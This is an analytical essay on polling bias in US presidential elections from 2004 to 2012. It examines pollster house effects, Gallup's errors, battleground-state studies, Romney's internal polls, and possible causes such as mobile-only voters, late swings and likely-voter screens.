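Each pollster's error is its house effect plus the same 2.2 points. The gaps between pollsters were known before the election, and the result changed only the zero point from which their errors are measured. PPP, in the middle of the group, had looked the most reliable, but Democracy Corps turned out to be right.

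Polls rarely come from the same day, so a model also has to let true support change over time. Simon Jackman's *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* does this for the 2004 Australian election, separating changes in opinion from sampling error and from each pollster's bias. Support for the governing Coalition rose steadily in the opening weeks and then barely moved, and a good portion of the differences between polls came from the pollsters' methods. After an election, an analyst can set true support on the last day to the actual result. Estimating support backwards from that result through the campaign turns the house effects into estimates of bias.

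The noise matters most for pollsters with few polls. Andrew Gelman, a statistician who worked on a model of the 2020 polls, warned readers about this in *Estimated house effects biases of pre election surveys from different pollsters* (2020). The model started from the assumption that house effects had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so most would be under 2 points either way. Suppose a pollster's only poll, of 1,000 people, has a candidate 3 points above the other polls. The sampling error on one candidate's share is about 1.6 points, so the best estimate of the house effect is

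3 × 1.5² / (1.5² + 1.6²) = 1.4 points.

The model attributes the other half of the gap to chance. If ten such polls average 3 points above the others, the estimate of the pollster's bias rises to 2.7 points. This assumes that the pollster's methods stayed the same. Gelman added that each poll also has its own error, which depends on what was happening while it was in the field. He saw no reason to attribute most of the differences between pollsters to politics, because pollsters collect and adjust their data in different ways.

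*Another Look at Survey Bias* (2012), published four days before the 2012 election on Votamatic, the forecasting site of the political scientist Drew Linzer, tried to establish an unbiased baseline for the polls before the result was known. A few large firms had published most of the state polls, and they disagreed systematically. Hundreds of smaller firms had published only a few polls each. Linzer assumed that the small firms' biases would cancel out and used their combined polls as a neutral standard. These polls agreed with those of Quinnipiac, SurveyUSA, YouGov and PPP, while those of Rasmussen, Gravis Marketing and American Research Group were more favorable to Romney. If the first group was right, the second was understating Obama's support by about 1.5 points and his margin over Romney by about 3.

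The ordering held up fairly well in the final national polls. The error was +4.9 for Rasmussen, +3.9 for Gravis and American Research Group, and +1.9 for PPP and YouGov. But PPP and YouGov were too Republican as well. Linzer's assumption is reasonable for errors that differ from firm to firm, but it fails for errors that most firms share. Linzer acknowledged that if most of the polls were biased in the same direction, there would be no way to know before election day.

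That autumn, Sean Trende of RealClearPolitics and Jay Cost of the Weekly Standard also argued that the polls formed two clusters, because pollsters assumed two different electorates, and that the cluster favouring Obama was wrong. If so, averaging would mix bad polls with good ones. Linzer replied that even if half the polls overstated Obama by 3 points and half were unbiased, a chart of all of them would still have one peak. The arithmetic supports Linzer for polls of ordinary size. Two equally large bell curves with the same spread merge into a single peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. With 800 respondents, two standard deviations are 3.5 points of support, so a 3-point gap would not produce a second peak. The lack of a second peak therefore didn't refute Trende and Cost, but they could hardly have seen one in the polls either.

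Linzer also checked the state polls against the model's estimates and found 96% of them within the theoretical 95% margin of error. This is good evidence that the pollsters differed from each other by little more than sampling error, but because the estimates came from the same polls, it does not show that the pollsters were right on average.

### The polling houses of 2004

After the election, an analyst can measure each pollster's bias from its last poll alone. This requires few assumptions but leaves a standard error of about 3 points in the lead. Using 25 of the pollster's polls from the whole campaign reduces the standard error to about 0.6 points, but the analyst must then estimate how opinion moved over that time and assume that the pollster's error stayed constant.

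Pickup and Johnston (2008), in *Campaign trial heats as election forecasts*, compared methods of estimating the bias of individual polling houses and of the industry as a whole. They first worked out analytically how each method should perform, then applied each one to the 2004 polls. They sought the most efficient unbiased estimates, meaning those that are right on average and vary least around the true value.

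They found that a third of the polling houses had large and statistically significant biases, but that the industry as a whole "converged on the truth". Both can be true because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average. A forecaster in 2004 could therefore have been misled by following a single pollster, but was much less likely to be misled by the average.

The verdict on the industry is a little more favourable than Traugott's list of final polls would support. The 19 leads in that list were on average 1.5 points too favourable to Kerry, with a standard error of 0.5 calculated from their scatter. Some entries overlap, because ABC News and the Washington Post shared a poll, Battleground appears three times and Gallup appears twice. Counting each survey once leaves 15, which still average 1.5 points too favourable to Kerry, with a standard error of 0.6. That average is about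 two and a half standard errors from zero, so the lean toward Kerry probably wasn't due to chance.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. An error of 1.5 points in the margin is only about 0.7 points in each candidate's share, which many people would call convergence. A model of the whole campaign can also differ from a simple average of the last polls, especially when some pollsters, like Gallup, allocate undecided voters in their final figures. The polls as a whole seem to have come close to the 2004 result, with a slight lean toward Kerry, and the biases of individual pollsters seem to have been a larger problem than that shared lean.

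### Gallup, Rasmussen and the television networks in 2008

In *Evidence of Systematic Bias in 2008 Presidential Polling*, written a month before the election, Adleman and Schilling (2008) tried to measure the differences between pollsters. They compared each poll that five television networks had published between 12 March and 29 September with the Gallup and Rasmussen tracking polls reported on the same day. Comparing polls from the same day removes most of the effect of changing opinion.

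The 42 network polls reported on the same day as a Gallup poll were on average 2.67 points more favourable to Obama than Gallup's. They were more favourable to him 31 times and less favourable 6 times. If both outcomes were equally likely, a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur about 4 times in 100,000. In 29 comparisons with Rasmussen, the network polls were on average 1.48 points more favourable to Obama.

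Tracking polls average several days of interviews, so reports from neighbouring days share respondents. Adleman and Schilling therefore repeated the comparison with network polls spaced far enough apart to avoid the overlap. The gaps grew slightly, to 2.87 points for Gallup and 1.94 for Rasmussen, and both remained significant. Adleman and Schilling also ranked the networks from right to left as Fox, CNN, NBC, ABC and CBS.

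They compared the networks and Gallup to two scales, one of which reads 2.7 pounds heavier than the other. The owner knows that at least one is wrong, but not which. The election a month later provided a result against which both could be checked. In the table, the final polls' errors are measured against Obama's certified lead of 7.3 points.

| Pollster | Obama's lead in the final poll | Margin error |
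|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen | 6 | +1.3 |
| Fox News | 7 | +0.3 |
| CNN | 7 | +0.3 |
| NBC/Wall Street Journal | 8 | −0.7 |
| ABC/Washington Post | 9 | −1.7 |
| CBS | 9 | −1.7 |
| Gallup | 11 | −3.7 |

The networks' polls averaged an 8-point Obama lead, 0.7 points too high. Apart from two ties, they finished in the order that Adleman and Schilling had given them. Rasmussen still showed a lead 2 points smaller than the networks' average. Concluding in September that the networks were biased toward Obama and Rasmussen was neutral would have been roughly half right, since the networks slightly overstated his lead and Rasmussen slightly understated it.

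Gallup moved from 2.67 points to the right of the networks to 3 points to their left, and it overstated Obama's lead by more than any of them did. This shift of nearly 6 points has a standard error of about 2.7, which includes the sampling error in the final polls and the uncertainty in the earlier gap. Chance could therefore explain much of the shift, but probably not all of it.

In Gallup's *Final Presidential Estimate* (2008), Obama led McCain by 53% to 42% among likely voters, and by 55% to 44% after Gallup allocated the undecided. His lead was similar across the last four reports, at 8 to 11 points. Gallup had reported results for registered voters in the summer and September, then switched to likely voters in October. That change should have moved its results toward McCain, because likely-voter screens usually reduce the Democrat's lead. In the final poll, the screen reduced Obama's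 lead by only 2 points, from 13 among registered voters to 11 among likely voters.

Gallup had also assumed that 64% of adults would vote, when the actual figure was about 58%. A looser screen lets in more people who won't vote, and registered voters were more favourable to Obama than likely voters were. The high turnout estimate may therefore have contributed to the error, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because going all the way from registered to likely voters made a difference of only those 2 points.

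The October paper itself contained evidence that house effects can drift. Between mid-June and mid-July Gallup was mostly more favourable to McCain than Rasmussen, then for more than a month mostly more favourable to Obama. Adleman and Schilling took every third day's reports to avoid shared interviews and found that 11 of 12 consecutive differences favoured Obama. A run that lopsided appeared in only 31 of 100,000 random shuffles of the differences. They admit that they noticed the run before they tested it, which makes the evidence weaker than that figure suggests. Still, Gallup's house effect evidently changed, and the model with one constant per pollster assumes that it doesn't.

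### Gallup's miss in 2012

In 2012 Gallup missed in the opposite direction from 2008. Its final poll had Romney ahead by 50% to 49%, an error of +4.9 points, and critics treated it as the failure of the year. For a sample of 2,551 likely voters, that error is outside the usual 95% limits if the test ignores weighting. It is just inside them if the standard error is raised by 30%, as Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest for some leading polls.

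The table separates Gallup's error into industry bias and house effect. Gallup's final estimates come from the American Presidency Project and Pew, and the industry's average error comes from the first table in this section. Subtracting that average from Gallup's error gives its house effect, or how far Gallup differed from the average pollster.

| Year | Gallup's final estimate | Margin error | Industry's average error | Gallup's difference from the average |
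|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Tie | −2.5 | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| 2008 | Obama by 11 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.0 |
| 2012 | Romney by 1 | +4.9 | +2.7 | +2.2 |

Over half of Gallup's error in 2012 was common to the industry, whereas its 2008 error, which attracted much less attention, was mostly its own. The final column changes sign between 2008 and 2012, as the industry bias does.

Gallup's 2012 tracking poll had Romney ahead by 6 points for 15–21 October and by 5 for 22–28 October. Other pollsters showed a much closer race. Pew had a tie for 24–28 October, and CBS and the New York Times had Obama ahead by 1 for 25–28 October. A forecaster in late October could therefore see a house effect of around 5 points, more than twice the difference in Gallup's final poll.

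Gallup investigated and published its findings in June 2013. The New Republic's *Gallup Report* describes experiments on every element of the survey design, from which Gallup identified four main problems. One was the likely-voter model. Another was that, within the large regions it used for weighting, Gallup had interviewed too few people in the Eastern and Pacific time zones. The other two were how it asked about race and ethnicity, which affected the weighting, and how it chose landline numbers. Outside critics had already raised most of these problems.

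Gallup's method of sampling landlines was flawed, but the flaw appears to explain little of its error. In April 2011 Gallup stopped dialling landline numbers at random and began choosing them from lists, which left out households with unlisted numbers. Democracy Corps found that the likely voters this excluded supported Obama by 58% to 36%, a lead of 22 points, but made up only 2% of the likely voters whom random dialling could reach. If everyone else favoured Obama by about 3.5 points, leaving out this group would lower his lead by 0.02 × (22 − 3.5), or about 0.4 points. Weighting by race and ethnicity would recover part of that, and The New Republic judged the effect negligible.

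Faults peculiar to Gallup, such as its use of listed landlines, can explain why it differed from other pollsters, but not the 2.7 points by which the average pollster also overstated Romney. If Gallup had fixed all these faults, its final poll would have shown Obama ahead by about 1 point, in line with the industry but still nearly 3 points short of his actual margin.

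## Pollster bias in the battleground states

Forecasting who will win the presidency requires accurate polls in the few states that either candidate could carry. In *Analysis of Battleground State Presidential Polling Performances, 2004–2012* (*Statistics and Public Policy*, 2015), Ole Forsberg and Mark Payton compared how pollsters performed in those states in all three elections. They found no significant differences between pollsters in 2004 or 2008, but in 2012 the pollsters differed a great deal, and all of them overstated Romney's support.

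### How the study compared pollsters

Forsberg and Payton counted a state as a battleground if RealClearPolitics rated it a toss-up. This gave them 17 states in 2004 (after they dropped Hawaii, where no major pollster had worked in the last days), 10 in 2008 and 11 in 2012. For each state, they used each firm's last poll that ended within 10 days of the election and calculated its margin error.

A pollster's average error depends on which states it polled. Suppose polls were generally 5 points too Republican in Nevada and 1 point too Republican in Ohio. A firm that polled both states would average 3 points too Republican, and a firm that polled only Ohio would average 1 point, even though the two did equally well in Ohio. Forsberg and Payton therefore estimated an adjusted mean for each pollster, the average error it would have had if it had polled every battleground state. In this example,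 both firms have an adjusted mean of 3 points too Republican.

The calculation treats each poll's error as a sum:

error = overall average + pollster effect + state effect + noise

The analysis uses states as statistical blocks, meaning that it compares pollsters within each state before combining the states. It assumes that the gap between two pollsters is the same in every state. If one firm is bad at reaching Latino voters, its true gap with other firms will be larger in Nevada than in New Hampshire, and that difference will become part of the model's noise.

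An analysis of variance then compares the spread among the pollsters' adjusted means with the noise. If the pollsters differ by no more than the noise would produce, the p-value is large. Forsberg and Payton also tested whether each adjusted mean differed from zero.

Only Florida and Ohio are on the battleground lists for all three elections, so the results are not three trials in the same states. Bush had carried all ten of the 2008 states in 2004. Different organizations may also have worked on polls listed under the same firm's name. In 2008, for example, Rasmussen did some of its state polls with Fox News, and Mason-Dixon did some with NBC.

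### No clear differences in 2004 and 2008

In 2004, SurveyUSA leaned furthest toward Kerry among firms that polled more than two of the states, with an adjusted mean of −3.31 points. Quinnipiac leaned furthest toward Bush, at +2.81. The p-value for the comparison of all 10 pollsters was 0.20, so differences at least this large would occur about one time in five if the pollsters all had the same bias.

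A gap of 6 points between two pollsters' state averages can arise by chance, because each average rests on few polls. Abramowitz (2004) ranked that year's state pollsters by how many winners they had called. SurveyUSA had polled only 6 states, American Research Group (ARG) 7, and Rasmussen and Mason-Dixon 10 each. With 800 respondents, the sampling error on a lead is 3.5 points, so an average over six states has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and an average over three states about 2. Ten unbiased pollsters with six states each would typically show a gap of 4.5 points between the highest and lowest averages. With three states each, the gap would be about 6 points.

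For the same reason, the test could easily have missed real biases. A firm that was truly 2 points too Democratic and polled six states would have had only about a 28% chance of a significant result. Quinnipiac's 2.81 points would be a serious bias if it were real, but we can't determine from the 2004 data whether it was.

SurveyUSA was the only firm in 2004 whose adjusted mean differed significantly from zero. Ten tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one such result even if no pollster is biased. Forsberg and Payton ran 33 of these tests over the three elections, so they should have expected one or two false positives, and SurveyUSA may well be one of them.

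In 2008 the 14 pollsters differed even less (p = 0.40) and none was significantly biased, although Quinnipiac came close. Other evidence also suggests that state polls did well that year. Keeter and colleagues report an average candidate error of 1.6 points, or 3.2 points on the margin, for 146 state presidential polls from the last week or so of the campaign. Sampling error alone would make unbiased polls of 800 people miss the margin by 2.8 points on average, so other sources of error can have added little.

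### All the pollsters missed on one side in 2012

In 2012 all nine adjusted means were positive. The nine appear to include the Romney campaign's private polls, which Forsberg and Payton added to the public ones. Four differed significantly from zero (p < 0.01 for each). Rasmussen overstated Romney by nearly 5 points on average, and both Rasmussen and ARG overstated him by significantly more than the other firms did.

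Chance in the separate samples can't explain four such results in nine tests. But the p-values are still too small, because the test treats the states as if each provided independent evidence. Suppose a pollster misses by 3 points on average over 11 states, and the random part of its error in each state is 3.5 points. The average has a standard error of 3.5/√11, or 1.06 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.005. Now suppose that a late swing or a faulty turnout model also moves all 11 errors together. The average errors of the national polls in the three elections (−1.2, −0.7 and +2.7) had a typical size of 1.8 points. Polling more states does not reduce this part of the error, so the standard error becomes

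√(1.8² + 1.06²) = 2.1 points

and the p-value rises to about 0.15. The pollster did miss by 3 points, whatever the p-value. What becomes doubtful is whether its methods would produce a similar miss in another election.

The comparison between firms is more reliable because errors they all share cancel out. Those errors therefore can't explain why Rasmussen and ARG were further off than the rest.

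Two other comparisons of the 2012 state polls used different rules and found a similar pattern. Votemaster, in *How Well Did the Pollsters Do?*, used each firm's last poll in every state it had polled since 1 October, whether or not the state was close. YouGov scored 14 firms, including itself, on their state polls from the last 30 days. It reported errors in Obama's share, so the table shows twice those figures as approximate margin errors.

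| Pollster | Votemaster: margin error | States | YouGov: margin error | Polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARG | +4.1 | 7 | +5.0 | 13 |
| Quinnipiac | +2.6 | 8 | +1.4 | 10 |
| Rasmussen | +2.4 | 21 | +3.2 | 49 |
| Marist | +1.3 | 9 | +0.7 | 13 |
| PPP | +1.2 | 22 | +1.0 | 60 |
| SurveyUSA | +1.1 | 14 | 0.0 | 22 |
| Angus-Reid | −1.2 | 5 | +0.5 | 11 |
| Pharos | −1.3 | 7 | −3.3 | 11 |

In both lists, 11 of the 14 firms leaned toward Romney. Weighted by how much each firm polled, the average error was +1.5 points in Votemaster's list and +1.2 in YouGov's. YouGov used an early vote count, and the final count would probably raise its figure. The state polls were therefore biased in the same direction as the national polls, but by less than the national average of +2.7. PPP, which many commentators described as Democratic-leaning, also slightly favoured Romney.

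Rasmussen's error was about twice as large in the battleground states as in Votemaster's wider set of states. If Rasmussen polled all 11 battlegrounds and its error there was about 5 points, its errors in the other ten states must have averaged close to zero.

The choice of states may explain part of this. A state is more likely to be rated a toss-up if its polls are close, and polls can be close because they understate the eventual winner. Obama won Michigan by 9.5 points in 2012, and it would hardly have made the list if the polls had shown that lead. A state where the polls overstated the winner's lead is more likely to look safe and be left out. In 2004 Bush won nine of the study's states and Kerry eight, and in 2008 the candidates won five each, so this effect would roughly have cancelled out. In 2012 Obama won ten of the eleven, so it would have pushed nearly every state's average error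 toward Romney. National polls, which involve no selection of states, leaned the same way, so the bias was real, but the battleground figures probably exaggerate it.

### The Romney campaign's own polls

Romney's pollster, Neil Newhouse, interviewed voters every day and combined the results into two-day averages. After the election, an aide gave some of the final figures to a reporter. The New Republic's *The Internal Polls That Made Mitt Romney Think He'd Win* discusses them, and Daily Kos (2012) lists the averages for 3 and 4 November in all six states. Most of the results below are rounded to the nearest point.

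| State | Romney campaign's poll | Result | Margin error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | Romney by 3.5 | Obama by 5.6 | +9.1 |
| Colorado | Romney by 2.5 | Obama by 5.4 | +7.9 |
| Iowa | Tie | Obama by 6 | +6 |
| Minnesota | Obama by 4 | Obama by 8 | +4 |
| Wisconsin | Obama by 4 | Obama by 7 | +3 |
| Pennsylvania | Obama by 3 | Obama by 5 | +2 |

Minnesota was not a toss-up state, so Forsberg and Payton could use only the other five. These had an average error of +5.6 points, about as bad as Rasmussen's and much worse than that of most public pollsters.

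An aide chose which five states' polls to leak, so they are not a fair sample of the campaign's polling. Newhouse told The New Republic that his polls were much more accurate in most of the other swing states. In Ohio, they had Romney behind by 2 points, and he lost by 3. But the campaign expected to win Florida and Virginia and lost both.

The errors were large enough to change the Romney campaign's view of the race. Romney would have had 267 electoral votes, three short of a majority, if he had won New Hampshire, Colorado and Iowa along with North Carolina, Florida and Virginia. BuzzFeed News' *The Republicans' Other Internal Numbers Predicted Defeat*, however, describes projections by Alex Gage, who had long worked for Romney, that pointed to a loss.

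The campaign also thought Romney was gaining. In New Hampshire he trailed 48% to 45% on 1 November and led 50% to 43% on 4 November, a swing of 10 points. If Newhouse interviewed 500 people each night, the change between two nights would have a standard error of about 6 points, so a swing of 10 is only moderately unusual. Newhouse ruled out any huge movement but thought there might be some. A Democratic pollster suggested to The New Republic that by the last few days only committed partisans were still answering the phone. Newhouse rejected this and suggested that polling on a Sunday might have been the cause.

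Romney's campaign had assumed that undecided voters would move to him as the challenger. If its polls in Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and Minnesota were otherwise right, about 80% of undecided voters in those states chose Obama. In Iowa, even all of the undecided voters would only just have explained Obama's result, so the poll there must have been wrong about people who had already decided.

### Voters without landlines

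Forsberg and Payton attribute the 2012 errors mainly to pollsters reaching too few people who had only a mobile phone. By 2011, about 38% of American adults lived in households with mobile phones but no landline, up from about 8% five years earlier. Calling them cost more because the law required pollsters to dial mobile numbers by hand, and most automated pollsters left them out. These adults were younger and poorer than average. In the exit poll, Obama won 60% of voters under 30 and 44% of those 65 and over.

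To test this idea, Forsberg and Payton compared the polls' errors with the percentage of mobile-only households in each 2012 battleground state, adjusting for differences between pollsters. Each additional percentage point of mobile-only households was associated with an additional 0.46 points of error toward Romney (p = 0.005). They offered this as a possible explanation, but the American Statistical Association's *New Study Finds Battleground State Polling Worked Until 2012 Election* (2015) stated it as fact in a subheading.

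The slope looks too steep. Suppose a pollster calls only landlines, a share *c* of voters have none, and Obama's lead among those voters is *g* points larger than among similar voters with landlines. The poll then understates his lead by *c* × *g* points. A slope of 0.46 per percentage point requires *g* to be 46 points, so Obama's share would have to be 23 points higher among the voters the poll missed. In 2008 Keeter and colleagues found a difference of 16 points between the two groups in the chance of voting for Obama. It fell to 11 after they controlled for the characteristics that pollsters usually weight by, and to 5 when they added income, marital status and home ownership. A gap of 11 points in share would give a slope of about 0.22, and only if every pollster ignored mobile phones.

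The slope also implies errors that did not occur. In a state where 30% of households had no landline, those households would account for almost 14 points of error, but even Rasmussen's polls missed by under 5 points on average. For both figures to be right, Rasmussen's polls would have to be about 9 points too Democratic in a state where everyone had a landline.

The p-value of 0.005 probably overstates the evidence too. The percentage of mobile-only households takes just one value per state, so there are only 11 values, however many polls each state has. Other differences between states can also affect the slope, and language may be one of them. Campaigns & Elections' *The demise of polling has been greatly exaggerated* reports that about a quarter of Hispanic respondents in Nevada chose to answer in Spanish, and that Obama's support was 24 points higher among them than among those who answered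 in English. If a pollster replaced the Spanish speakers with English speakers, it would understate Obama's share among Latinos by about 6 points and his lead by 12. Where Latinos were 14% of voters, as in Colorado, this would produce an error of 1.7 points in the statewide margin.

The 2008 national polls provide a more direct check, because some pollsters called mobile phones and others didn't. The 11 landline-only polls had an average candidate error of 0.8 points and split almost evenly between overstating and understating Obama. According to Keeter and colleagues, the six polls that included mobile phones had the same average error, with four overstating him and one understating him. With so few polls, this is only weak evidence that leaving out mobile phones was harmless.

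Pew's own surveys showed a bias from leaving out mobile phones. Across six surveys in the autumn of 2008, Obama led by 9.9 points among registered voters in the full samples, and by 7.6 points when Keeter and colleagues used only the landline interviews and weighted them the same way. Leaving out mobile phones reduced his lead by 2.3 points. The effect varied from survey to survey, reaching 5 points in the last one and reversing direction in two others. Such a bias doesn't necessarily make a poll less accurate, because an error in the other direction may offset it.

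State polls in 2008 were consistent with a small Republican bias in landline polls. Of 237 such polls in races for president, senator and governor, 125 were too favourable to the Republican and 86 to the Democrat. By 2012 the percentage of adults without a landline had almost doubled. If the 2.3-point bias Pew found had grown in proportion, a landline-only poll would have been about 4 points too Republican, close to the errors of the worst state pollsters.

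If the bias came from not calling mobile phones, polls that did call them should not have shown it. Harry Enten of the Guardian compared the 2012 national polls by type in a column that Raw Story reprinted. The table compares the average leads with Obama's certified margin of 3.9 points, which was larger than the margin in Enten's early count.

| National polls in 2012 | Period | Obama's average lead | Margin error |
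|---|---|---|---|
| All polls | After the first debate | 0.3 | +3.6 |
| Live interviewers, mobile phones included | After the first debate | 0.1 | +3.8 |
| All polls | Final week | 1.3 | +2.6 |
| Live interviewers, mobile phones included | Final week | 1.2 | +2.7 |
| Internet polls | Final week | 1.8 | +2.1 |

Polls that used live interviewers and called mobile phones were no more accurate than the rest. Excluding Gallup, Obama's average lead in these polls in the final week rises to only 1.5 points, still 2.4 short of his winning margin. Internet polls, which don't need phones, also leaned toward Romney. Failing to call mobile phones therefore can't be the main cause of the industry-wide error in 2012. National polls also leaned Republican in 2000, when very few people had given up their landlines.

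Failing to reach mobile phones could still help to explain why some firms were less accurate than others. During the 2012 campaign, The New Republic's *Obama Further Ahead In Live Interview Polls; Robots Favor Romney* noted that automated polls in Virginia, Ohio and Florida were better for Romney than live ones, though there were few live state polls to compare. But automated pollsters differed widely. PPP and SurveyUSA, which both automated their calls, had errors of about 1 point in Votemaster's comparison, while Quinnipiac, which used live interviewers, had an error of 2.6 points.

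Comparing final automated and live polls may also hide a difference in quality. *Robo-Polls* (Clinton and Rogers, 2013) studied 159 polls from the 2012 Republican primaries, more than two-thirds of them automated. Automated and live polls were equally accurate on average, but automated polls did significantly worse when no live poll had yet come out in the same contest. Some automated pollsters may have adjusted their results to match the live polls, in which case their accuracy depended partly on other firms' interviews. In a general election, such adjustments would spread any bias in the live polls to the automated ones.

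### A late move to Obama

Forsberg and Payton also consider that voters may have moved to Obama in the last days, perhaps because of his response to Superstorm Sandy, which hit the East Coast a week before the election. A late shift would affect every type of poll, so it fits the shared error better than mobile phones do. Gallup found that Obama gained 5 points relative to Romney between its last poll before the storm and its final one, and suggested that he might have kept gaining until election day.

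Real late changes in voters' preferences sometimes cause polling errors. AAPOR's *2016 Election Polling Report* (2023) lists them among the best-supported reasons state polls understated Donald Trump's support in 2016. About 13% of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania decided in roughly the last week of that election.

The 2012 numbers are harder to reconcile. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (Bon, Ballard and Baffour, 2017) found that an average of 3.5% of respondents to national polls in the last week were undecided. About 87% of them would have had to choose Obama to turn his lead of 1.3 points into 3.9. If 1.3% of the electorate had switched from Romney to Obama, that would also have been enough, and it is much less demanding. But these voters would have had to switch very late, since polls from the final week were still 2.6 points off, and Obama's average lead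 that week was only 1 point larger than in all the polls since the first debate. Newhouse's polls, which may not be reliable, showed Romney gaining.

### Misjudging who would vote

Newhouse and some of his colleagues blamed their error mainly on an electorate that was younger and less white than they had expected. They had also paid close attention to enthusiasm. Romney did better among people who rated their interest in the election at 8 or more out of 10, and these people made up 80–90% of the campaign's samples but a smaller share of the actual electorate.

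The racial make-up of the electorate can explain only some of the error. The New Republic pointed out that New Hampshire and Iowa are mostly white and that Obama won white voters in both. Even in Colorado, a poll with half the electorate's share of Latinos would understate Obama's lead by only about 3 points if Latinos there preferred him by 71% to 27%, as they did in the national exit poll. That leaves nearly 5 points of the campaign's 7.9-point error unexplained. An enthusiasm measure that favoured Romney supporters within each racial group could have caused some of the rest.

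Public pollsters may have made a milder version of the same mistake. Daily Kos' *Likely voter polling screens were skewed toward Romney* (2012) blamed their likely-voter screens, and Gallup's own review later named its likely-voter model as one of its problems. In Pew's 2008 surveys, moving from registered to likely voters reduced Obama's lead from 9.9 points to 8.2. If screens removed a similar amount in 2012 and the people they excluded did vote, this would account for well over half of the national error. It would also explain why polls with and without mobile phones missed by similar amounts, because both kinds used such screens.

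This makes turnout the most plausible single cause of the shared error, but the evidence for it is indirect. A proper test would compare each firm's registered and likely voters with the people who actually voted, which requires knowing how the firm chose its likely voters. Many firms don't make this public. AAPOR's *Evaluation of the Methodology of the 2008 Pre-Election Primary Polls* (2009) says that some firms "pay only lip service" to disclosure standards and that others lack the resources to answer questions about their methods.

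## Error shared by all polls of a race

All the pollsters in the 2012 battleground comparison overstated Romney. A poll's error has two parts, one shared by all polls of the race and one that differs from poll to poll. A single poll isn't enough to separate them. If a state's only poll is 3 points too Republican, the pollster may have drawn an unlucky sample, or any pollster working in that state might have made the same mistake. With twenty polls, the gap between their average and the result gives an estimate of the shared error, and their spread around the average shows how much the other part varies.

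The main studies of state polls measure error in a candidate's share of the vote, while the battleground averages are in points of margin. The studies' figures must therefore be doubled to compare the two.

### Errors too large for sampling alone

Walsh, Dolfin and DiNardo (2009), in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Pre-Election Polling*, tested whether state polls behave like random samples. They took 1,857 presidential polls from PollingReport, completed between June and election day in 2000, 2004 and 2008, and allocated undecided respondents in proportion to the candidates' support. They then standardised each error by dividing it by the standard error for a random sample of that size:

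*z* = (*p* − *μ*) / √(*μ*(1 − *μ*)/*N*)

where *p* is the candidate's share in the poll, *μ* is the share in the vote and *N* is the sample size. If a poll of 625 people has a candidate at 53% who goes on to win 50%, the standard error is 2 points and *z* is 1.5. Standardising puts polls of different sizes on the same scale. If the polls were random samples of the people who voted, *z* would average 0 and have a variance of 1.

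In the 704 polls from the last two weeks, the variance of the errors was 1.58 times what random sampling would produce for the Republican's share and 1.89 times for the Democrat's. The square roots are 1.26 and 1.37, so typical errors were 26% and 37% larger. For all the polls since June, the variance was more than three times what sampling would produce, but those errors also include real changes of opinion.

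Weighting alone, without any bias, could account for the excess variance in the last two weeks. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues got their 30% correction to the standard error from the full weights of 21 surveys that ABC, CBS and Gallup conducted in 2012. This correction multiplies the variance by 1.3² = 1.69, which falls between the two figures of 1.58 and 1.89. Many state pollsters may have used simpler weights than these organisations did, so this doesn't prove that weighting was the cause.

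Walsh and colleagues call the polls biased, though not in the sense of favouring one party. In the last two weeks, the polls understated support for the Republican by an average of 0.47 points and for the Democrat by 0.43. Both can be too low because the polls overstated support for minor candidates. The average error in the Republican's margin over the Democrat was −0.47 − (−0.43) = −0.04 points, so over the three elections together the polls hardly favoured either party.

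Another limitation of the variance is that it mixes the two kinds of error. A variance of 1.6 could come from polls that agree within each state but miss by different amounts in different states, or from polls that scatter widely within each state but average out to the exact result. Averaging would make only the second group more accurate.

### Polls compared with the previous result

Walsh and colleagues also compared the polls with a very crude forecast, in which each state votes for the same party as in the previous election. The table gives the percentage of wrongly predicted winners; tied polls appear to count as wrong.

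| Polls | Polls | Previous winner, counted once per poll | Previous winner, counted once per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, since June | 19.6% | 27.0% | 23.4% |
| 2004, since June | 27.0% | 12.9% | 6.5% |
| 2008, since June | 15.1% | 34.1% | 18.0% |
| All three years, last two weeks | 19.2% | 28.4% | 19.7% |

When both methods face the same mix of states, polls from the last two weeks do much better than the crude forecast, at 19.2% wrong against 28.4%. The paper's conclusion that the crude forecast is competitive, at 19.7% wrong, rests on a comparison that is unfair to the polls. The 19.7% counts every state once, including safe ones, while the polls' 19.2% counts every poll, and pollsters concentrate on close states. One race in the data had 80 polls and others had only one.

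The exception is 2004, when the previous result was much more accurate than the polls. Only three of the 46 states in the data changed sides that year, so almost any forecast based on 2000 would have looked good. About 7% of the 2004 polls were ties, but even without counting those as misses, the polls were wrong about the winner 20% of the time. Forecasters don't know beforehand how many states will change sides. In 2008 nine did, and the previous result was wrong more than twice as often as the polls.

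### Shading results toward expectations

A pollster who gets a very odd sample may suspect bad luck and move the published figure closer to what seems plausible. Walsh and colleagues call such a pollster an "honest Bayesian", because combining new data with prior knowledge is a respectable way to make an estimate. But a poll with a margin of error is supposed to report the result of its own sample, without that adjustment.

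Their model treats the pollster's expectation as if it came from *m* extra interviews. If the pollster expects a share *P*, and the sample of *N* people gives *x*, the published figure is

(*mP* + *Nx*) / (*m* + *N*)

Suppose the pollster expects 50%, gives that expectation the weight of 300 interviews, and gets 56% from 600 real ones. The published figure would be (300 × 50 + 600 × 56)/900 = 54%.

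Only the firm sees the 56%, so Walsh and colleagues looked for signs of shading in the published polls. They used a regression to predict each poll's figure for the Democrat from the actual result in that state and the result there four years earlier. If pollsters published what their samples showed, the weight on the actual result should be 1 and the weight on the earlier result should be 0.

| Year of the polls | Weight on the actual result | Weight on the previous result |
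|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| 2004 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| 2008 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

When the researchers added the 2000 and 1996 results to the 2008 regression, the weights on the 2008 and 2004 results were almost equal, at 0.49 and 0.50. They interpret this as pollsters giving equal weight to their samples and their expectations.

A simpler explanation is that voters changed their minds. The regressions use all polls since June. If many voters in the summer of 2008 still leaned the way they had voted in 2004 and shifted during the campaign, unshaded polls would fall between the 2004 and 2008 results, as these do. Repeating the regression with only polls from the last two weeks would be a better test. The 2004 figures are also evidence against a general habit of shading, because the weight on the previous result was close to zero and its standard error of 0.10 rules out a weight as large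 as the one in 2008.

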